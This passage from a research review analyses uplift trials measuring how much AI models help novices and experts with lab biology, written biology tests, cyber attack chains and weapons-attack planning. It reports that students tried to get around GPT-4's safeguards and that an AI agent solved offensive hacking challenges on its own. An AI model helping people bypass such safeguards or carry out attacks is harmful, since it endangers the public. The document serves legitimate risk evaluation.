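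The most useful recommendation for anyone interested in a different population is that researchers share anonymised data on each participant, including skill, AI literacy, actual AI use and outcome. Where full publication would be dangerous, Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest sharing the details with a restricted group.

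## What have trials with novices found?

Most of the evidence on novices comes from two studies that used nearly the same AI models and got very different results. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, AI made no detectable difference to how many people completed the main set of tasks. In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI were more than three times as accurate as those without it.

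### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Participants in the laboratory trial attempted five tasks. Three "core" tasks stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The other two were accurate pipetting and measuring RNA. The main outcome was success at all three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without AI (6.6%) achieved.

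| Task | Success without AI | Success with AI | Uplift in points | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 4 | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 14 | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | −3 | 0.85 |
| Producing virus | 12% | 18% | 6 | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 4 | 1.58 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 | 0.79 |

The 95% confidence interval for the main outcome runs from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. Chance could also explain the differences on the individual tasks, though the one for growing cells was close to statistically significant (P = 0.059). On that task, people with AI succeeded about six days sooner on average and needed fewer attempts.

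Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 63% of the comparison group, a statistically significant difference. But excluding the other participants makes the comparison less fair, and Hong and colleagues did not adjust for testing several tasks. If AI had no effect, at least one of four independent tests would still be significant about 19% of the time.

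A panel of subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 12% of the control group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Their forecasts were about 5 points too high for the control group and 22 points too high for the AI group.

The trial's results are inconsistent with the forecast on one measure but not on the other. The forecasters predicted an uplift of 15 percentage points, which is well outside the trial's confidence interval. They also predicted an uplift ratio of 2.25, which is inside the interval for the ratio (0.24 to 2.62). That interval is wide because, when only about 6% of people succeed, a few extra successes are enough to double the rate.

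Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, writes in a post for the research organisation METR that the result led several forecasters to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, their forecasts of biological risk also moved closer together after they saw the result and each other's answers. The forecasters thought that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. They evidently did not expect risk to rise in proportion to laboratory success, which makes sense if other things also limit the number of attacks.

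### Partial progress and the pooled estimate

Counting only final successes ignores people who got most of the way. Hong and colleagues therefore divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and recorded how far each participant got. The AI group was ahead on 21 of them, the exception being the last step of assembling DNA. (Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, counts 16 of 17 in its own summary.)

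This evidence is weaker than it looks because the steps are not independent. Everyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, and the first step was simply starting the task. If more people in one group start, that group can stay ahead at every later step without being any better at them. An analysis of the furthest step each person reached supports a more cautious conclusion. For each task, it puts the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%.

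Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further are more likely to succeed eventually. That is plausible for a patient attacker, but AI might also just bring more people to a step they can't complete.

In an analysis added after the planned ones, the researchers pooled all five tasks in a statistical model. The model assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so it uses results from tasks with many successes to help estimate the effect on tasks with few. It estimates that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The probability of any benefit is about 86%.

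For the three core tasks together, the same model gives a ratio of 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35), higher than the observed 0.79 because it also accounts for the AI group's better results on other tasks. This estimate deserves more weight if growing cells, where most of the clear benefit appeared, is a good guide to harder work. The upper limit may be the most useful part, since it makes an uplift of more than about 2.6 times unlikely for these people, tasks and models.

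### Did some participants gain more than others?

A few people did much better than the rest. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could attempt virus production, so anyone who both produced virus and assembled DNA had completed the core tasks. Nine people across both groups did so, compared with the roughly four who would have if success at producing virus were unrelated to success at assembling DNA.

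Reasoning ability explains some of this. In the cell-growing task, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on a non-verbal reasoning test had about 1.9 times the odds of success (successes per failure). Access to AI multiplied the odds on the same task by about 1.8.

People who do better overall don't necessarily gain more from AI. Hong and colleagues tested whether AI's benefit varied with reasoning ability, prior laboratory experience, prior use of AI or use of YouTube, and found no clear differences. They tested this only for the task of growing cells, because too few people succeeded at most of the other tasks.

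This is weak evidence that no modifiers exist, because the estimates are very imprecise. For each additional standard deviation of laboratory experience, AI's effect on the odds of success was multiplied by an estimated 0.68 (95% interval 0.34 to 1.36). AI might therefore multiply the odds of success by only a third as much for someone one standard deviation more experienced, or by a third more.

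The participants, mostly undergraduates, were also too similar in laboratory experience to show how uplift varies with it. On a 30-point scale of prior experience, 84% scored 10 or less and the average was just under 5. Suppose, for illustration, that uplift rose by 1 percentage point for every point on this scale. Uplift would differ by only 5 percentage points between participants who scored 2 and 7, and detecting that difference would take thousands of people. It would differ by 25 percentage points between a novice who scored 2 and a technician who scored 27, but the trial excluded such technicians.

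Academic knowledge varied more, but the published tests do not include the natural comparison between participants from biological fields and those from other fields. They did include prior use of AI, and people who reported more of it seemed to gain less, if anything. That result was also well within the range of chance, and the amount of AI use people report may be a poor measure of how well they use it.

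*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that novices are the wrong people to study, because uplift for experts matters more and will come first. The trial had no experts, so it can't settle whether this is right.

### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

A common explanation for the small effect is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put into words. Some of what participants reported fits this. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, perhaps because videos can demonstrate techniques. People with AI also became less convinced over the eight weeks that it was helping them.

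But the models also gave bad advice on assembling DNA, often producing incorrect sequences and recommending the wrong materials. Participants with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates. Choosing materials from a list takes no manual skill, so a lack of manual skill can't explain why AI didn't improve participants' choices.

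SecureBio and RAND later examined the participants' transcripts in *Why Didn't LLMs Uplift Novices in the Lab?* According to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*, they found that the models often gave incorrect advice, which suggests that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier.

Predicting future uplift depends partly on whether novices failed because of wrong advice or because they lacked manual skill. If wrong advice was the main cause, a more accurate model could raise their success rate even if the novices were no more skilled. If they lacked manual skill, better text would help less. Frequent errors in the advice don't show how many failures it caused, because a participant might have noticed the mistake or failed anyway. Comparing success at the same step after right and wrong advice would be more informative, but people who ask better questions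 probably get better answers and may also be better at the work.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a ten-person pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In an early version of the study, volunteers used a ChatGPT model that could see and speak, and it often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Romero-Severson and colleagues then switched to ChatGPT o1, which communicated by text. This seemed to avoid the problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

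The final pilot gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a three-day task of making bacteria produce a harmless protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI succeeded, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to it would still occur about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The paper gives the internet-only group's total as three, but the successes it describes add up to two.

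Staff also helped participants who got stuck, so the results don't show what novices could do without an expert. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the pilot as a test of whether such studies are feasible, and argue that small studies should focus on describing how AI helps. That seems sensible, because ten people are too few to establish how large the uplift is, though they can reveal a problem like the red button.

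### The same kind of help at a computer

Zhang and colleagues used eight sets of tasks. Six were written tests, including the Virology Capabilities Test and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. The other two involved coding or designing a long series of steps. Participants had 90 minutes for a typical test question and up to 13 hours for the longest task.

Overall, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, or to roughly 3.5 times its original level. Zhang and colleagues report 4.16 times the accuracy, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87, but that figure is an odds ratio, which is larger than the uplift ratio when AI helps. A 5% success rate means one success for every 19 failures, and multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18%.

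Assisted novices also outscored experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. They averaged 27.7% on the virology test, compared with 22.2% for experts, and 41.3% on the human-pathogen test, compared with 31.0%. On a test of general molecular biology they scored 25.3%, below the experts' 32.5%. These comparisons favour the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

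On most tests, the best model did better alone than the novices did with AI. On the molecular biology test, the model scored 49.2% and the assisted novices scored 25.3%. About 83% of the assisted participants tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. People who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which suggests that some participants rejected correct answers. Deferring more helps only where the model is usually right. In the laboratory DNA task, it could have led participants to order more of the wrong materials.

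The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, where assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. But a few participants found some of the questions posted online in full, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early. Web access may therefore explain part of the novices' lead.

AI did not help on the longest task, a problem in virology. People without AI averaged 58% and people with it 53%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and they suspect that AI would have helped most with finding it.

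The study's design also limits what the overall figure can show. The same ten people did all the written tests, so their habits strongly affect the result. They alternated between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern, and may have carried knowledge from one condition into the other. They earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers. This gave them little reason to cheat, as Zhang and colleagues point out, but also little reason to persist with a hard question when they had no AI.

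About 90% of the assisted participants showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. This figure comes from an automated reading of their written comments, so it doesn't prove that the safeguards never got in the way.

### Why do the two results differ?

The published figures of 4.16 and 1.42 exaggerate the gap because the first is an odds ratio and the second is a ratio of success rates. As ratios of success rates, they are about 3.5 and 1.4, so uplift was roughly 2.5 times as large at the computer. A rough calculation from the two published intervals puts that factor between about 1.2 and 5, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, though the true gap could be small.

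| | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153, mostly undergraduates | 10 with non-STEM backgrounds, 47 with STEM backgrounds |
| Time | Up to 156 hours for all tasks | Up to 1.5–13 hours per task |
| What participants had to produce | A physical result | A written answer or code |
| Success without AI | 7–78%, depending on the task | About 5% overall |
| Main models | o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4, later GPT-5 | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 and Claude Opus 4 |

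High success rates without AI explain some of the gap in uplift between laboratory and computer tasks. In the pipetting task, 78% of the control group succeeded, so the uplift ratio could not have exceeded 1.3. But in the three hardest laboratory tasks, between 7% and 18% of the control group succeeded, which left room for ratios of five or more, and the actual ratios were between 0.85 and 1.58. The gap also remains when uplift is measured in percentage points. Success rates rose by an average of 5 points on the five laboratory tasks and about 12 points on the computer tasks, although the rate for growing cells rose by 14.

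**Model versions** explain very little, because both studies mostly used the same generation of models. The small differences should have favoured the laboratory group, which had models without safety classifiers and got GPT-5 for the last two weeks.

The laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, which gave the control group a chance to catch up. Half of the AI group had succeeded at growing cells by day 31, and half of the control group by day 45, so part of AI's benefit was speed, which a count of final successes doesn't show. Catching up can't explain the small uplift on the harder laboratory tasks, because most people in both groups never succeeded at them. In the computer-based study, extra time tended to widen the gap, because the control group's scores barely changed while the AI group's rose on most tests.

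The ten people who took the written tests probably knew less biology than the laboratory participants, so they may have had more to gain from a model's knowledge. But AI also raised the average score of people with STEM backgrounds from 17% to 78% on one of the coding tasks. Because these two groups did different tasks, we can't separate the effect of background from the effect of the task.

**Skill in using AI.** Both studies found signs that people used AI poorly. In the laboratory, people who used it more did not do noticeably better at growing cells. This is weak evidence that more use would not have helped, since participants who were struggling may have asked more questions. Righetti suspects that trials like his may understate what AI can do in the real world, because many participants are slow to learn to use it and outside developers may need months to build useful tools around a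 model. Neither study randomly varied how much AI training people received, so neither can show how much of the gap comes from skill.

**The type of task** seems the most likely main cause. A novice can get full credit on a written test by copying a correct answer, but in a laboratory she has to turn the answer into a physical result, usually over many steps. If a model gave correct advice on each of ten steps 80% of the time, independently (invented figures), its advice would be correct on all ten only 11% of the time. A novice could notice a mistake and try again, as the trial allowed, but that takes knowledge she may not have.

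The two studies can't confirm this explanation, because they differed in participants, time available and how people used AI, as well as in the type of task. A better test would have the same people, using the same models, complete a written version of each laboratory task before attempting it. If AI greatly improved their written plans but not their laboratory results, the problem would lie in carrying out the plans. If it did not improve the plans either, researchers should look first at the AI's advice and how people asked for it.

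## Does uplift grow or shrink with the user's skill?

The two novice studies can't show how uplift changes with skill. One hypothesis, skill levelling, is that beginners gain most because AI supplies knowledge experts already have. The other, skill complementarity, is that experts gain most because they ask better questions, catch the model's errors and know how to carry out its advice.

In research on ordinary work, workers with little experience or low initial performance usually gain most from AI, according to *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026). In one example, AI helped support agents resolve 15% more issues per hour on average. Novice and lower-skilled agents gained 30–34%, while the most experienced gained little. The paper's own experiment found that AI substantially helped participants with more and less education, but it also found signs that those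 with more education used AI somewhat more effectively, for example by writing more detailed prompts.

Both mechanisms can operate at once, as a simple formula shows:

uplift = (1 − p₀) × c − p₀ × d

Here p₀ is a group's success rate without AI, c is the share of its failures that AI turns into successes, and d is the share of its successes that AI turns into failures. Skilled people have fewer failures for AI to fix, which favours levelling. But they may also be better at using the AI's help, which would raise c and favour complementarity. In the invented example below, AI never turns a success into a failure, so d is zero.

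| Group (all figures invented) | Fail without AI | Failures AI turns into successes | Uplift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 90% | 10% | 9 |
| Trained people | 60% | 50% | 30 |
| Experts | 20% | 90% | 18 |

Uplift first rises with skill and then falls, so neither hypothesis is right across the whole range. If a better AI did more of the work itself and fixed 90% of failures in every group, the uplifts would be 81, 54 and 18 points from the least to the most skilled group, and the levelling hypothesis would be right.

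The last term of the formula matters mostly for experts, because AI can only cause failures among people who would have succeeded without it. Bad advice can lower a novice group's success rate by at most 2 percentage points if the group succeeds 2% of the time without AI, but it can lower an expert group's rate by up to 80 points if that group succeeds 80% of the time.

Skill in the subject may also matter less than skill with AI. In Anand and Idan's experiment, prior knowledge didn't predict gains, but people who were poor at questioning the model and checking its answers gained little or did worse. Giving participants conceptual maps of the subject reduced the differences between their results. In a trial that compares experts with novices, a difference in AI literacy could therefore look like an effect of expertise.

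### Hacking with and without AI

For the UK AI Security Institute, RAND ran the main cyber trial that compares skill groups. Aguirre and colleagues gave half of their 157 participants access to AI models, including o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, between September 2025 and January 2026. The participants included novices and "technical" participants, some of whom had a background in cybersecurity. They attempted three "attack chains", each covering an attack from start to finish.

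On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among technical participants. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder chains, with or without AI. Most of the uplift estimates for completing a chain were not statistically significant, and Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence that novices gain more as limited.

The 13-point gap between the two uplifts could have a wide margin of error. Suppose half of the 157 people were novices and each skill group was split evenly between AI and no AI, giving about 39 people in each of the four combinations. Suppose also that 20% of novices and 90% of technical participants would complete the easiest chain without AI (these figures are invented). The gap's 95% confidence interval would then run from about −10 to +36 points, which is consistent with much greater gains for novices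 but also with somewhat greater gains for technical participants.

Novices who completed a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI as without it, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences were not significant either, and they compare only people who finished. If AI helps some slow people finish who would otherwise have failed, their times lower the AI group's average speed, so the comparison understates how much AI speeds people up. That could happen more often among novices, so 2.2 and 1.4 may not reflect the true difference between the groups.

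AI helped novices most with the first questions in a chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, as opposed to "execution" uplift, which would be equal at every step. If they are right, most of the 18 points came from people who would otherwise have struggled to get started. A novice who had already learned the basics might gain less.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study at Meta, found a similar pattern with a much weaker model. The participants were 62 employees, half of them experts in attacking computer systems and half with technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Each spent an hour on a hacking challenge without AI, then an hour on a different challenge of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model at the time.

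The non-experts completed 22% more phases of the attack with AI and took about nine minutes less per phase. The experts completed 6% fewer phases with AI and saved less than two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant, and no non-expert finished a whole challenge. One expert complained that the model often slowed them down by being too helpful. Such delays might make an expert fail at a task they would have completed without AI.

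The order of the two challenges weakens this evidence for levelling. Since everyone worked without AI first, any improvement from practice counts as a benefit of AI. Beginners probably learn more from an hour of hacking than professionals do, so practice alone could make non-experts appear to gain more. Wan and colleagues list this kind of learning among the possible explanations for their results, along with time pressure in the second hour and participants' reluctance to interrupt the model's long answers.

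A hacking competition showed the opposite pattern. According to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026), the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams using AI agents, which can carry out steps themselves, with 958 human-only teams on 36 challenges. Experienced teams with AI were considerably more productive than those without it, while less-skilled teams with AI did worse. Unlike RAND's trial, this may not be a fair comparison. If teams chose whether to use AI, strong teams keen on new tools may have differed from other strong teams in many ways, and weak teams may have turned to AI because they were struggling.

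### Two biology studies from 2024

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 experts, all biologists with PhDs and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Within each group, half had only the internet and half also had GPT-4. Participants wrote answers to five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Specialists marked the answers out of ten without knowing which ones involved AI.

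| Average gain with GPT-4, out of 10 | Students | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| Completeness | 0.41 | 0.82 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for multiple comparisons, though it notes that the accuracy result would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy. The difference between experts' and students' gains is even less certain. If individuals' average scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an invented figure), the 0.63-point gap in accuracy gains would have a standard error of 0.6, so chance could easily produce a gap that large.

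The two groups also used different versions of GPT-4. Experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while students had the standard version and spent a fair amount of time trying to get around its safeguards. A text search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of students' conversations and 1% of experts'. Using GPT-4 to classify the responses showed a smaller difference, with 28 affected responses among students and 17 among experts. Either way, the trial can't separate the effect of expertise from that of a more compliant model.

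The students might also have had an advantage because about half of them used language models every day, compared with very few of the experts. OpenAI found no effect of previous use on accuracy, but the groups were too small to rule one out. It also looked at ten responses from each group and found that experts asked more detailed questions, as the complementarity hypothesis predicts.

The marking scheme may have increased the experts' advantage, because an answer that missed an early step earned no accuracy points for later ones. If GPT-4 told an expert and a student the same two later steps, the expert, who already knew the early steps, would get points for both, while the student, if they had missed an early step, would get none.

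RAND's 2024 red-team study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest gives no usable comparison between skill levels. According to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), RAND randomly assigned 15 teams of several types to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model from the summer of 2023. The plans were about equally viable with and without AI (p = 0.64, meaning that a difference at least as large would arise by chance 64% of the time if AI had no effect).

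With 15 teams, the study could have detected only a very large overall effect and had no realistic chance of showing which types of team gained most. OpenAI suggested that its own result might have been more positive because its study had more participants, gave experts an unrestricted model, marked answers differently and used much shorter tasks that people did alone. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 had no browsing or data-analysis tools in OpenAI's trial and today's AI systems are far more capable.

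### How floors and ceilings create either pattern

When nearly everyone fails a task even with AI, the measured uplift is close to zero for every group (a floor effect). When experts nearly always succeed without AI, they have little room to improve (a ceiling effect). A trial can therefore find that uplift shrinks or grows with skill just because of how hard its tasks are.

The example below assumes that AI triples the odds of success for novices and experts alike, and that an expert's odds without AI are always 12 times a novice's.

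| Task (all figures invented) | Novices, without → with AI | Novices' uplift | Experts, without → with AI | Experts' uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.8% → 2.4% | 1.6 points | 9% → 23% | 14 points |
| Medium | 14% → 33% | 19 points | 67% → 86% | 19 points |
| Easy | 40% → 67% | 27 points | 89% → 96% | 7 points |

In percentage points, experts gain far more than novices on the hard task and far less on the easy one, although the AI's effect on the odds is the same throughout. Novices have the higher uplift ratio on all three tasks. A researcher who tested only the easy task would report levelling, while one who tested only the hard task and measured uplift in points would report complementarity.

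*Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that if AI adds the same amount to everyone's output, the proportional gain in productivity is smaller for people who already produce more. The paper calls this narrowing of differences "arithmetic" and argues that the economic question is whether AI does add a fixed amount regardless of the user's skill. It predicts a fixed gain on tasks where the AI can generate the output itself, but larger gains for skilled people on analytical tasks beyond the AI's competence, and it cites evidence that high-ability consultants did gain more.

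A ceiling effect could explain much of RAND's cyber result. With the invented success rates used earlier, 90% of technical participants would complete the easiest chain without AI, so their uplift could be at most 10 points. A gain of 5 points would mean that AI fixed half of their failures. Novices' gain of 18 points would be out of a possible 80, so AI would have fixed only 23% of their failures. The same result would show levelling when measured in points but complementarity when measured by the share of failures fixed. To choose between these readings, we need each group's success rates with and without AI, not just the uplifts.

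Floor effects can also hide uplift in studies that grade written plans. In a study run at Amazon, Gupta and colleagues asked 527 non-experts to plan attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, with and without an unreleased AI model. They counted uplift as "material" only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of a measure's range, both when people planned from scratch and when they revised an existing plan. Only the radiological plans met this standard on any measure.

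But technical experts gave the AI-assisted biological plans only a 7% chance, on average, of successfully delivering a weapon. Material uplift on that measure required a gain of 10 points, which was impossible even if the unaided plans had scored zero. Other measures, such as the accuracy of each stage, did leave room for a gain. The failure to find material uplift on the delivery measure shows only that the assisted plans were still poor, and isn't evidence that AI made no difference to them.

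Gupta and colleagues excluded both ends of the skill range. They argue that people with no technical training couldn't act on a model's instructions, and that experts already know enough to plan an attack, so including experts would inflate the measured effect. In effect, they assume that uplift is small at both ends and largest toward the lower part of the middle. That is plausible, but their study can't test it because it excluded both ends.

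Including experts also wouldn't inflate the estimate of uplift in a randomised trial, because the trial would compare experts with AI to experts without it, and the knowledge they already had would cancel out. Gupta and colleagues have a better reason for leaving out experts. They think most safety frameworks are concerned with whether a model enables people who couldn't otherwise pose a threat. But several companies' thresholds also cover help for experts, and a trial of non-experts can't show whether a model meets those thresholds.

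A skill floor can also disappear quickly. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reran the RAND trial's challenges with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs its own commands. Using models available in April 2026, the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Participants in the original trial, who had up to eight hours and help from 2025 chatbots, almost never completed the harder challenges. The researchers put no meaningful hacking knowledge in their prompts and intervened only when a process stopped responding.

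If novices could use the agent equally well, AI would eliminate nearly all failures in both skill groups. Uplift would be close to 100 points for everyone on the hardest challenges, where almost nobody succeeds alone, and larger for novices than for experts on the easiest one. The user's skill would hardly affect the result, which is the most extreme form of levelling. However, Sperisen and colleagues ran the agent themselves and did not test novices. They acknowledge that some non-technical people may find it daunting to install and run, though chatbots can help with that. The targets also had nobody defending them, and an expert's judgement might matter more against a defender who notices and responds.

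### Do the cyber and biology results conflict?

In RAND's cyber trial, novices gained 3.6 times as many points as technical participants, whereas in OpenAI's biology trial, experts gained 3.5 times as much accuracy as students. The evidence doesn't support the conclusion that AI generally helps novices more in hacking and experts more in biology, even though the two results appear to show this.

The lower-skill and higher-skill groups in one trial don't match those in the other. RAND designed its cyber trial to study people below the level of expert hackers, so its technical participants were not equivalent to OpenAI's experienced biologists. OpenAI's students were not really novices either, since their median age was 25 and they were more educated and experienced than OpenAI had expected. The cyber trial therefore compared people of low and middling skill, while the biology trial compared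 people of middling and high skill. If we put both results on one scale, people in the middle would gain least, which neither hypothesis predicts.

Task difficulty is a better explanation. RAND's 18 and 5 points come from its easiest chain, where technical participants may have been scoring near the maximum. OpenAI's experts had much more room to improve, since very few participants scored 9 or 10 on any task except coming up with ideas. Students could also lose most of their marks by missing an early step. An AI that helped everyone equally could produce both results, as in the easy and hard rows of the invented example.

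The two results also use different measures. RAND's figure is the share of people who completed a whole chain, while OpenAI's is a graded score for written answers. A participant in the cyber trial could get much further along a chain without raising the completion rate, and a student's score could rise from 3 to 5 without bringing her any closer to a complete answer. Because 18 percentage points and 0.88 marks out of ten can't be converted to a common scale, only the direction of the two results can be compared.

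Even the direction of each trial's result is uncertain, because under the illustrative assumptions above, the gap between skill groups is only about one standard error in each trial. If skill had no effect on uplift, two independent trials would still show gaps in opposite directions half the time. The experts also had an unrestricted model, which is another reason to doubt that the biology result reflects skill.

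The results are compatible, but they don't establish a common pattern. Even within hacking, Meta's study suggests that less skilled people gain more, while Hack The Box's competition suggests the opposite. In the laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that people with more experience gained less, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out the reverse. Less skilled people seem most likely to gain more where the AI can do nearly the whole task itself, as agents now can on some hacking challenges. Where people must judge the AI's advice or carry it out by hand, the trials so far don't show which group gains more.

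### Nobody has tested experts at the laboratory bench

No published trial appears to have randomly assigned experienced scientists to work in a physical laboratory with or without AI. Gupta and colleagues' comparison of earlier studies includes three laboratory trials. Two are the trials already described, with 153 and ten novices, and the third is an Anthropic study of eight people that reported no statistical analysis. OpenAI's experts only wrote answers, and Anthropic's later trials with PhD biologists likewise tested only written work.

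Neither experts' written answers nor novices' results show whether AI would help experts produce a physical result. Novices' results don't settle this because experts differ from novices in two ways that have opposite effects on uplift. An experienced scientist might notice when a model recommends the wrong materials, as models often did in Hong and colleagues' trial, and could carry out good advice more reliably, so she could benefit more from AI. But she would also need less advice, which would reduce the benefit.

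Repeating the novice trial with experts would not settle whether uplift grows or shrinks with skill. More than half of the novices grew cells successfully without AI, and nearly all experienced laboratory scientists presumably would, so researchers would measure almost no uplift on that task however useful the AI was. They would need harmless tasks that experts complete about half the time without AI, or outcomes such as speed and cost that still vary when everyone succeeds. To compare experts with novices, they would also need tasks that range in difficulty, so that each group has some it completes only part of the time.

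Recording skill in detail would help researchers check whether uplift peaks at intermediate skill, which they would miss if they only compared "experts" with "novices". *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* recommends recording as much about each participant as ethics rules allow. Researchers could record years of laboratory work, familiarity with the specific techniques and AI literacy separately.

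Until someone runs such a trial, any figure for laboratory uplift among trained people or state teams is an assumption. The existing evidence is consistent with a figure close to zero or with one larger than the figure for novices.

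## How can a trial's result be reweighted to other users?

When a trial has tested several kinds of user, an analyst can estimate what its results imply for a population with the same kinds of people in different proportions. Statisticians call this problem transportability, which concerns when and how an effect measured in one population can be applied to another. Medical researchers have long faced it, because the patients who join a trial often differ from the patients doctors treat. For example, Cole and Stuart (2010), in *Generalizing Evidence From Randomized Clinical Trials to Target Populations*, took an HIV trial that had enrolled 1,156 Americans in 1996 and standardised its result to a specified target population.

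Suppose 200 people take part in an uplift trial and half of each skill group gets AI. The success rates below are the true rates for each group, and the last column shows an assumed mix of would-be attackers.

| Group (all figures invented) | People in the trial | Success without → with AI | Uplift | Share of the trial | Share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 140 | 2% → 4% | 2 points | 70% | 20% |
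| People with some training | 50 | 12% → 20% | 8 points | 25% | 50% |
| Specialists | 10 | 30% → 50% | 20 points | 5% | 30% |

The trial's average uplift is 0.7 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.05 × 20 = 4.4 points. This is correct for a population that is 70% novices, but specialists, who gain most, are six times as common in the target population as in the trial.

### Averaging groups or weighting people

The simplest correction is standardisation, which averages the groups' uplifts, weighting each group by its share of the target population instead of its share of the trial. In the example, this gives 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 20 = 10.4 points, more than twice the trial's average.

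*External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) applies the same averaging to success rates and calls the result a "transport formula". The target population's success rate is 0.2 × 4 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 25.8% with AI and 15.4% without it. The uplift ratio is therefore 1.68, close to the trial's 1.75.

Three groups are easy to average, but an analyst who also wants to account for AI literacy, age and persistence soon has too few people in each combination. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (Dahabreh, Robertson and colleagues, 2018) describes a way to handle this with regression models. The analyst fits one model to the participants with AI and another to those without it, each predicting success from a person's traits. The analyst then uses both models to predict success for every person in a sample from the target population. The average difference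 between the two predictions is the estimated uplift.

The alternative is to give each trial participant a weight. If x stands for a person's recorded traits, the weight is the odds that someone with those traits belongs to the target sample rather than the trial:

w(x) = P(target | x) ÷ P(trial | x)

*Transportability of Trial Results Using Inverse Odds of Sampling Weights* (2017) presents this method for medical trials. "Inverse odds" refers to the odds of being in the trial, which this formula turns upside down. Suppose an analyst somehow had a sample of 1,000 would-be attackers and pooled it with the trial's 200 participants:

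| Group (all figures invented) | In the trial | In the target sample | Odds of belonging to the target | Weight, scaled to average 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 140 | 200 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| People with some training | 50 | 500 | 10 | 2 |
| Specialists | 10 | 300 | 30 | 6 |

Each specialist now counts as six people and each novice as less than a third of one. The weighted success rates are again 25.8% with AI and 15.4% without it. When the weights depend on many traits, the analyst estimates the odds using a statistical model, usually logistic regression.

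Both methods give the same answer here because they use the same three groups. They can disagree when there are many traits, since standardisation then relies on a model of who succeeds, while weighting relies on a model of who joins the trial. Dahabreh and colleagues also describe "doubly robust" methods, which combine the two models and give the right answer in large samples if either model is correct.

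Weighting can also magnify chance differences between the people with and without AI, as Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues (2025) warn in *Transporting*. Suppose that seven of the ten specialists happened to get AI and three did not. Before weighting, specialists would make up 7% of the group with AI and 3% of the group without it. After weighting, they would make up 38% and 20%, and the success rates would differ by almost 4 points even if AI had no effect. Calculating the weights separately for each group prevents this, as Webster-Clark and colleagues did when they applied both methods to a breast cancer trial.

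That trial compared two kinds of chemotherapy. About 26% of its participants were aged 60 or over, compared with 60% of the 46,739 patients in the target population. The difference in six-year mortality between the treatments was 1.3 percentage points in the trial. For the target population, weighting gave an estimate of 2.4 points and outcome modelling gave 2.6. The similarity of these estimates suggests that the choice of model made little difference, but both methods used the same recorded traits, so a missing trait would have biased both.

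### What reweighting costs

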